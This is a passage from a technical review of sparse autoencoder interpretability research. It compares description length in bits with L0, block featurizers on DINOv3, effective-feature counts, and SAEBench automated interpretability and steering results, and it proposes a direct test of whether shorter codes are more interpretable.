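They took the tolerance from the rounding experiment described earlier, which allowed an error of about 20% of the variance for most tasks and 10% for depth estimation. They trained the predictors only on the original activations, so predictors retrained on the rounded ones might tolerate more error.

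However, rounding a patch's activation changes all of its numbers slightly, while a dictionary may omit one concept entirely. If a task depends on the missing concept, a 20% error from that omission could do more harm than the same error from rounding. It would be safer to set the tolerance by running the predictors on the dictionaries' own reconstructions.

Blocks save bits because one label identifies several directions. Suppose a featurizer has 8,192 blocks of three directions each, and 16 blocks are active. There are "8,192 choose 16" possible sets of active blocks, so identifying the right set takes about 164 bits. An SAE with the same number of directions has 24,576 latents, and 48 of them must be active to send as many strengths. Identifying those takes about 497 bits, or 333 more.

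The SAE's extra bits let it combine any 48 directions, while the block featurizer has to take them in threes, so the SAE should leave less error. Suppose it leaves exactly the tolerated amount in each of the activation's 768 dimensions. By the formula for correcting leftover error (without smoothing), the block featurizer would have to leave about 1.8 times as much before the corrections used up the 333 bits it saves on labels.

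In the published comparison, the Grassmannian featurizer's code was shortest with blocks of two to four directions, and the best size was smaller when there were more blocks. The vanilla version's best size was between one and three, so in some settings single directions did at least as well as blocks. The group lasso version did best with the largest blocks, but left more error to correct. The minima in code length were shallow, so these sizes are approximate.

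One weakness of the comparison is that each curve holds the number of blocks and the number of active blocks fixed while the block size changes. Labels then take the same number of bits for blocks of one and blocks of three, so the saving along the curve comes from sending three times as many strengths, which take extra bits but leave less error to correct. An SAE with more active latents might get some of the same benefit.

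A fairer comparison would match the number of directions and strengths, and Fel and colleagues used two settings that match on both. One is a featurizer with 16 of 8,192 four-direction blocks active, and the other is an SAE with 64 of 32,768 latents active. Both have 32,768 directions and 64 strengths. Identifying the active blocks takes about 164 bits, and identifying the active latents takes about 664. The gap is large enough that blocks probably do give a shorter code, but the total also depends on how much error each method leaves.

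Fel and colleagues also measured a method that treats each activation as a blend of regions. Its code was long because it gives some weight to every region. Keeping only the region with the largest weight shortened the code substantially and hardly changed the explained variance. L0 would also penalise those small weights, so this result doesn't show that counting bits is better than counting active latents.

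### How many dimensions a concept uses

A block of 16 directions may use only some of them. Fel and colleagues measured how many a block uses by computing its stable rank, which compares the total variation in the block's numbers with the variation along its strongest direction. The stable rank is 1 if all the variation is along one direction, and 3 if it is spread evenly over three.

The average stable rank levelled off at about three, even when blocks could have 16 directions. According to the post about the work, the stable rank of such blocks rarely exceeds four. Fel and colleagues conclude that most concepts in DINOv3 have two to four dimensions, and they think this is why blocks of two to four directions give the shortest description. They suggest that this low dimensionality may reflect the three-dimensional scenes in the images.

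Another of their measures, the effective rank, is much higher. It is based on entropy and also measures how evenly a block uses its directions, but it gives more weight to weak ones. For blocks of 16, it was roughly 60% to 66% of the maximum in the vanilla and Grassmannian versions, or about ten dimensions, and about 17% in the group lasso version, or fewer than three.

Both measures can be right if a block has one strong direction and many weaker ones. The stable rank is low because the strong direction accounts for most of the variation, but the weaker directions may still carry information. The number of dimensions in a concept therefore depends on how much variation a direction must have to count. With description length, the tolerance sets this threshold, since a direction whose variance is well below the tolerance adds few bits and removes little error. With a stricter tolerance, more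 of the weak directions would be worth sending.

### Bits and class detection disagree about size

Fel and colleagues also tested how well single blocks detect the classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each class, they looked for the one block that best distinguishes its images from the rest. They fitted a direction within the block, took the highest score over the 196 patches of an image, and chose the threshold with the best F1 score. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of the class's images that are detected.)

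Blocks had higher class-detection scores than single directions for every number of active blocks, and the advantage grew with block size. Blocks were also better than single directions by description length, but the best block size differed. For the Grassmannian version, description length was shortest with two to four directions per block.

Larger blocks have a built-in advantage in this test. A detector on one direction has only a sign and a threshold to fit. With four directions, it can also fit a separate mixture for each class, so one block can serve several classes. A single block of 768 directions could contain the entire activation. The test would then amount to training an ordinary classifier on the activations, which would probably score well but wouldn't separate any concepts. Preventing this requires a penalty for size, which description length provides.

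A similar problem affects the measure of how smoothly a concept's strength varies across an image. With 64 active blocks, the maps for blocks of four were about five times smoother than those for single directions, and this advantage also grew with block size. Smooth maps are easier to read, but a block that merges several neighbouring concepts would also produce a smooth map.

A test with a known answer gives better evidence that the blocks are meaningful. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models with the sun at different positions and searched for blocks that changed with the lighting. In a featurizer with blocks of three, they found one that tracked the amount of sunlight and another that tracked the shadows. Both did so on every object, so they seem to represent the lighting rather than the objects. Fel and colleagues expect an SAE would need many latents for this, one for each region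 and intensity.

That is a good example of a concept with an internal scale, but it comes from a search for lighting among thousands of blocks, so it doesn't show what share of the blocks a person could understand. Interpreting a block also takes more work than interpreting a latent. The directions within a block are arbitrary, because rotating them gives the same reconstructions. A researcher therefore has to find the main axes of variation first and then work out what each one means. The bit count includes the numbers along those axes but not this effort.

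### Counting effective features

Entropy can also measure how many latents a dictionary really uses. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, call the result the number of effective features. They add up each latent's strength over all inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives its share pᵢ. The number of effective features is then

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

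If four latents have equal shares, F is 4. If their shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, F is about 3.6. A latent that rarely fires, or fires only weakly, adds little to F.

In a test of the measure on 100 small networks that compress 20 features into five neurons, the count obtained from SAEs had a correlation of 0.94 with the count calculated from the networks' weights.

To see what happens as the dictionary widens, they used networks with 64 neurons trained on a simple task. The input selects one of three groups of four bits, and the network has to determine whether the number of ones in that group is odd. They trained SAEs with 32 to 1,024 latents on these networks. What happened to the count depended on the sparsity penalty:

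| Sparsity penalty | Effective features as the dictionary widens |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | Keep increasing over the whole range |
| 0.1 or more | Level off |
| 10 | The penalty suppresses the features |

Bereska and colleagues attribute the growth in the first case to feature splitting, and compare it to the measured length of a coastline, which increases as the ruler gets shorter. Splitting every latent in a dictionary into two equally used ones would double F without changing the network. When the count levels off, most of the extra latents presumably get little use.

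This matters for the MDL criterion because log₂ F is roughly the number of bits needed to name an active latent when the most used latents get the shortest names. The match is only rough because the shares depend on how strongly a latent fires as well as how often. Once F levels off, widening the dictionary hardly lengthens the names. But the simple upper bound still adds a bit per active latent each time the width doubles, so it can penalise a wide dictionary for latents it barely uses.

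Bereska and colleagues also applied the measure to published SAEs with 32,768 latents for Pythia-70M, a small language model. In one layer, about 21,000 latents fired at least once, but they calculated only 5,600 effective features. One of their captions instead gives a peak of about 10,000 for this layer. Naming one of 21,000 equally used latents takes 14.4 bits, while 5,600 effective features correspond to about 12.5 bits, so uneven use would save almost two bits per active latent.

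The count can't choose a dictionary by itself. It doesn't include the reconstruction error, L0 or the bits for the strengths, and a useless dictionary with a single latent always has F = 1. Bereska and colleagues did not hold the error fixed as they varied the width, so the point where the count levels off isn't necessarily where the code is shortest. They recommend using the measure to compare networks under the same SAE settings, not as a literal number of features.

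### The missing sweep on language models

Nobody appears to have published bit counts for language-model SAEs across different widths and sparsity levels at a fixed tolerance. This is a serious gap, because most SAE research concerns language models. The DINOv3 results can't fill this gap. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would suit language poorly, and they expect other kinds of structure, such as hierarchies or changes over time, to need other methods.

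Several studies come close. The GPT-2 calculation by Ayonrinde and colleagues uses bits but covers only one trained SAE. Mencattini and colleagues studied a range of SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma, but used L0 as the rate. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) counts bits for both the identities and the strengths of active latents. With 4,096 latents, each identity takes 12 bits. But the paper uses this count to measure how much data two AI agents exchange, not to find the best dictionary.

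*Beyond SAEs* (2026) has the kind of sweep that a bit count needs. It covers three widths and three levels of sparsity on the language model Pythia-160M, and reports L0, explained variance and how consistent the dictionaries are between training runs, but not bits. These are the results for one group of SAEs with the same width and about 32 active latents:

| Design | Explained variance | Duplicated latents | Match between training runs (1 is perfect) |
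|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.84 | 247 | 0.82 |
| TopK | 0.90 | 15 | 0.78 |
| BatchTopK | 0.91 | 13 | 0.78 |
| Matryoshka | 0.90 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.96 | 874 | 0.51 |

At the same precision, the simple upper bound gives all five dictionaries nearly the same number of bits, so the choice between them depends mostly on the error tolerance. If the tolerance is 5% of the variance, only the Matching Pursuit SAE qualifies, even though it has the most duplicates and its latents match least well between runs. On a second measure of consistency, it is level with TopK. The entropy count would add bits for the duplicates, but we can't tell how many without knowing how often each latent fires.

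Researchers could measure those firing rates on existing SAEs by running text through the model and recording the rounded strengths. It would be harder to find SAEs of different widths that meet the same tolerance and were trained equally well.

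## Do dictionaries with shorter codes score as more interpretable?

Researchers have scored hundreds of language-model SAEs for interpretability, but they have compared the scores with L0, reconstruction error and width, not with description length. Since L0 and width largely determine the bit count at a given precision, these comparisons give indirect evidence on whether dictionaries with shorter codes are more interpretable.

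### How the score changes with width and L0

The usual measure is the automated interpretability score. Karvonen and colleagues give a language model sequences in which a latent fires, with the active tokens highlighted, and the model writes a short explanation. They then give the model 14 new sequences without highlighting, four in which the latent fires and ten random ones. The model uses the explanation to predict which sequences activate the latent, and the score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over 1,000 latents.

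The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 targets from 20 to 640. The interpretability score generally rose with width for every design, and a lower L0 often raised it too. In Google's Gemma Scope collection, the score kept rising up to a million latents. At a fixed tolerance, a wider SAE usually needs fewer active latents and has a shorter code, so these trends suggest that SAEs with shorter codes often score as more interpretable.

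Other measures moved the opposite way. For most designs, wider SAEs had more feature absorption and were worse at keeping concepts in separate groups of latents. A higher L0 reduced absorption and made it easier to change one fact in the model without disturbing others. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise but say no single value is best for every task.

Part of the trend in the interpretability score may come from the test itself. If a latent is off in all ten random sequences, a model that always answers "none" scores 10/14, or 71%, without using the explanation. How often this happens depends on the SAE. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same test with sequences of 21 tokens. If firings on different tokens are independent, the average latent would fire in about 0.6% of random sequences in an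 SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 20, and in about 97% in an SAE with 4,096 latents and an L0 of 640. The real figures would be lower because the test ignores very weak firings. Answering "none" therefore works well for wide, sparse SAEs, whatever their latents mean, while for narrow, dense ones the model has to predict many weak firings.

Fuzzing, a related test in which the model judges whether highlighted tokens fit the explanation, has a more serious problem. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 latents and reconstructed which tokens had been highlighted. A rule that only checked whether the middle token was highlighted had a balanced accuracy of 98%, compared with 84% for the language models that read the explanations. This shortcut isn't available in SAEBench, which doesn't highlight tokens in its test sequences.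 But Chen's advice to report each score beside that of the best rule that ignores the explanation would also expose the "none" answer.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained SAEs on a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing. Those SAEs scored only slightly lower than SAEs for the trained model. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found concepts the model uses.

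### The audit of SAEBench

Mencattini and colleagues used the published SAEBench results to check nine possible measures of polysemanticity. They compared every pair of SAEs in which one was more efficient than the other, meaning that it had a lower L0 or a lower error, and neither was higher. Among TopK SAEs for Gemma, the more efficient SAE had the better automated interpretability score in 89% of pairs.

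They also ranked the SAEs by L0 and by error, added the two ranks, and correlated the sum with each measure. By their theory, allowing more active latents and more error should make less polysemantic dictionaries possible, so a good measure should have a correlation near +1. The correlation for automated interpretability was −0.68.

The table gives the share of pairs in which the more efficient SAE scored better, followed by the correlation with the predicted direction.

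| Measure | What it tests | TopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | Whether an explanation predicts firing | 88.6%, −0.68 | 99.3%, −0.63 |
| Unlearning | Removing biology knowledge but keeping the rest | 76.2%, −0.54 | 78.8%, −0.43 |
| Disentanglement | Changing one fact about a city or person but not others | 73.3%, 0.00 | 85.7%, −0.49 |
| Spurious correlation removal | Removing an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a classifier | 61.4%, −0.15 | 85.5%, −0.40 |
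| Targeted probe perturbation | Disrupting the detection of one class but not others | 52.5%, +0.13 | 86.2%, −0.49 |
| Isolation | The part of disentanglement about leaving other facts alone | 52.0%, +0.11 | 77.8%, −0.39 |
| Absorption | Whether general latents stay on when specific ones fire | 48.0%, +0.18 | 76.6%, −0.23 |
| Splitting | Whether one concept is spread over several latents | 44.1%, +0.21 | 41.1%, −0.11 |
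| Sparse probing | Whether a single latent detects a labelled concept | 35.1%, +0.19 | 70.9%, −0.30 |

Mencattini and colleagues conclude that automated interpretability may be an unreliable measure of polysemanticity. In their theory, pressure to use fewer latents and leave less error pushes an SAE to mix concepts, yet the automated interpretability score improves. They find this striking because the measure is the most resource-intensive in the benchmark.

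Someone who favours compression can read the same numbers as support for it. The dictionaries that describe activations more efficiently also have the latents that a language model can explain best, which is roughly what Ayonrinde and colleagues would hope for. The ReLU results support this reading more broadly, since the more efficient SAE usually did better on eight of the nine measures. The TopK results are mixed, and sparse probing mostly favoured the less efficient SAE.

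### Problems with both readings

The theorem behind the audit concerns the least polysemantic SAE that could exist within given limits on L0 and error. It doesn't imply how two trained SAEs should compare, because one may be worse in every way. In the earlier toy model with 50 features, for example, the SAE with an L0 of 11 mixed features less than the one with an L0 of 18. If the first SAE's error is also no higher, a perfect measure of polysemanticity would fail the audit on this pair.

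The theorem can't rule out any measure, because its proof works for any score, even a random number assigned to each SAE. The pairwise test is therefore an additional assumption about trained SAEs, and failing it doesn't disqualify automated interpretability.

A different weakness of the defender's reading is that the audit leaves out the bits needed to identify latents. For TopK SAEs of one width, raising K normally lowers the error, so neither SAE in a pair has both lower L0 and lower error. Most pairs in the audit must therefore differ in width or training. When two SAEs have the same K, the wider one usually has less error, and the audit counts it as more efficient because L0 doesn't include width.

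The comparison changes when code length is measured in bits. With 80 active latents and 7 bits per strength, the simple upper bound is 80 × (12 + 7) = 1,520 bits for 4,096 latents and 80 × (16 + 7) = 1,840 bits for 65,536. The wide SAE now has less error but a longer code, so the pair no longer belongs in the audit. If both SAEs meet the tolerance, the MDL criterion selects the narrow one, unless the wide one can meet it with fewer than 3 bits per strength. Automated interpretability scores rise with width, so the criterion would often select the SAE with the lower score.

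Other pairs would not change. If the wide SAE had only 40 active latents, it would take 920 bits and still be far ahead. An audit in bits would probably still show that efficiency and automated interpretability tend to agree, but it would include fewer pairs.

Differences in training may also explain some of the agreement. Karvonen and colleagues' release includes TopK and ReLU SAEs saved partway through training. For the Gemma layer they studied, it has 18 finished TopK SAEs (three widths at six sparsity levels), which form only 153 pairs. But if both measures used the same pairs, the audit's rates of 52.5% and 52.0% are too close to come from fewer than 167 pairs. In that case, Mencattini and colleagues must have included other SAEs, perhaps the partly trained ones. A partly trained SAE is likely to have more error and less interpretable latents than the finished version with the same width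 and L0. Such a pair would count as agreement, although the simple bound gives both SAEs the same number of bits.

### Removing the strengths

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, tested latents that can only be on or off. They worried that the exact strengths of ordinary latents carry uninterpretable information. For example, one latent in a small language model fired strongly inside Python comments but weakly in many unrelated contexts.

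Their method keeps the k largest encoder outputs, as in TopK, and sets each of them to 1. They mainly tested skip-transcoders, which use sparse latents and an extra linear map to predict the output of an MLP block from its input. They trained three versions of each on SmolLM2-135M, a small open model, and scored 400 latents by fuzzing and by detection. (In detection, the model judges whether a latent fires anywhere in a sequence, as in SAEBench.)

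In fuzzing, the binary latents scored at least as well as ordinary ones at every layer and sparsity level. But when Quirke and colleagues weighted each latent by how often it fires, the binary ones often scored worse, because a group of them fired very often and had no clear meaning. At one layer, the most common binary latent fired on more than half of all tokens, while no ordinary latent fired on more than 10%.

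The weighted score is more relevant to description length because it counts each latent in proportion to how often it appears in the messages. With 32 latents active per token, a latent that fires on half of all tokens supplies 1.6% of all firings, but it would count for only 0.003% of an unweighted average over 30,000 latents.

Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information in weak firings moved into the common latents, and that some polysemanticity may be impossible to remove. Their results are more favourable to binary latents on a larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B, where the binary version also scored higher on the weighted scores, by 0.80 to 0.66 in fuzzing and 0.70 to 0.67 in detection. That comparison used a single training run, so it is weaker evidence than the results for the smaller model.

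Removing strengths shortens the code by about a third if each active latent took 15 bits to identify and 7 for its strength. However, the binary versions reconstructed less accurately and increased the model's prediction loss more. To reach the same error, they would need more active latents or a wider dictionary, which could cancel the reduction in length. The experiment therefore doesn't compare codes of different lengths at the same error tolerance.

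Cho and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they trained a binary autoencoder partly on entropy. It had fewer very common latents than a TopK SAE but a lower average interpretability score. Training on entropy may prevent the common latents that Quirke and colleagues found, but it evidently doesn't guarantee more interpretable ones.

### Judging latents without explanations

A low automated score can mean either that the latent is unclear or that the explanation is poor. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* avoids this problem with intruder detection. The rater sees five short texts and has to pick out the only one in which the latent doesn't fire. Guessing gives 20% accuracy.

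In the paper, human raters, who were also its authors, did this task for 56 latents from SAEs with 32 active latents and were right 65% of the time. Their accuracy was above 80% for a third of the latents and below 30% for about one in seven. Language models gave similar results. The table shows how closely different scores matched human accuracy across the latents.

| Score | Correlation with human intruder detection |
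|---|---|
| Intruder detection by a language model | 0.84 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.50 |
| Similarity of the example texts | 0.48 |

SAEBench uses a form of detection, so the audit's main score is probably only a moderate guide to what people find clear. But the correlation of 0.50 comes from individual latents, and averages over many latents could agree better with human judgments.

Intruder detection also showed that a latent's meaning can depend on how strongly it activates. In one version of the task, five texts all activated the same latent, four strongly and one weakly. A language model picked out the weak one 51% of the time. If most latents were monosemantic and had only one meaningful level of activation, the model should have done no better than chance, which is 20%. The bits used to encode a latent's magnitude can therefore carry differences in meaning that a reader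 has to learn.

All of these SAEs had the same sparsity, so the results can't show whether intruder detection gets easier as the code gets shorter. But intruder detection would be a better choice than detection scoring for testing whether dictionaries with shorter codes are more interpretable.

### Interpretability and steering

Some researchers care more about using latents to change a model's behaviour than about interpreting them. Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs with 16,384 latents each, covering three language models, five designs and six values of L0. They compared each SAE's automated interpretability score with how well its latents steered the model. A language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the intended concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

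The rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.298, so, ignoring ties, the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steered better in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among SAEs with an L0 of about 50. At an L0 of about 520 it was −0.22, but with only 15 SAEs at each level, that could be chance.

The SAEs at each level have the same width and about the same L0, so their code lengths are about the same by the simple upper bound and can't explain much of the difference between them in interpretability and steering.

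Wang and colleagues then selected latents that strongly affect the model's confidence in its next token. This at least roughly doubled the average steering score, raising it from 0.133 to 0.328 on one Gemma model, for example. Interpretability was almost uncorrelated with the percentage improvement in steering (−0.07), which they take as evidence that interpretability matters even less for the latents that steer best. But an SAE that steers badly at first can easily improve by a large percentage, so this correlation doesn't show how interpretability relates to steering after selection.

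Quirke and colleagues also found only a loose relation between latents' interpretability scores and their effect on the model's predictions when they removed latents from a binary transcoder. They sorted the latents into groups by interpretability score, with about the same number of firings in each group. Removing any one group had nearly the same effect, except that two groups with very high scores mattered more. On the vision model DINOv3, the blocks that detected classes best were larger than those with the shortest code. Someone who wants a dictionary for steering or classification should test it on that task instead of relying on its code length or interpretability score.

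### The comparison still missing

A direct test would measure both description length and interpretability for a set of SAEs that meet the same tolerance. SAEBench credits three authors, including Ayonrinde, with exploring an MDL evaluation, but reports no results from it.

The SAEBench software already tracks how often each latent fires, which is enough to calculate the identity bits but not the magnitude bits. Researchers would probably have to train more SAEs to match the errors across widths, because the L0 targets double at each step.

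The SAEs would also need to be equally well trained. In the first SAEBench release, ReLU SAEs seemed to have less absorption than other designs. After Karvonen and colleagues improved the training, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption. They attribute the earlier result to the large number of latents that never fired.

For the ratings, a language model could do intruder detection on every SAE, and people could check a sample. Researchers should report averages both with and without weighting by firing frequency, since the two gave conflicting results for binary latents. The texts should also include near misses. Quirke and colleagues found a latent that scored perfectly for words about searching but stayed off for some uses of "search", which a test with random texts didn't reveal.

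The interpretability rating must not include sparsity, or it would partly agree with L0 by construction. *CE-Bench* (2025), for example, found a negative correlation between interpretability and its measure of sparsity, then added a sparsity penalty to its interpretability score and tuned the penalty to match existing results as closely as possible.

The most informative cases would be SAEs that L0 and description length rank differently. Suppose a 4,096-latent SAE meets the tolerance with 80 active latents and a 65,536-latent SAE meets it with 70. The wide SAE has the lower L0, but at 7 bits per strength its code takes 1,610 bits, while the narrow one's takes 1,520. If shorter codes are easier to understand, raters should do better with the narrow SAE. Such cases may be hard to find, because making a dictionary 16 times wider usually reduces the number of active latents by far more than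 ten.

The differences in ratings may also be small. If accuracy varies between latents with a standard deviation of 0.3, reliably detecting a five-percentage-point difference between two SAEs takes about 560 latents from each. At ten questions per latent, that is about 5,600 questions per SAE, which is practical for a language model but a lot for human raters.
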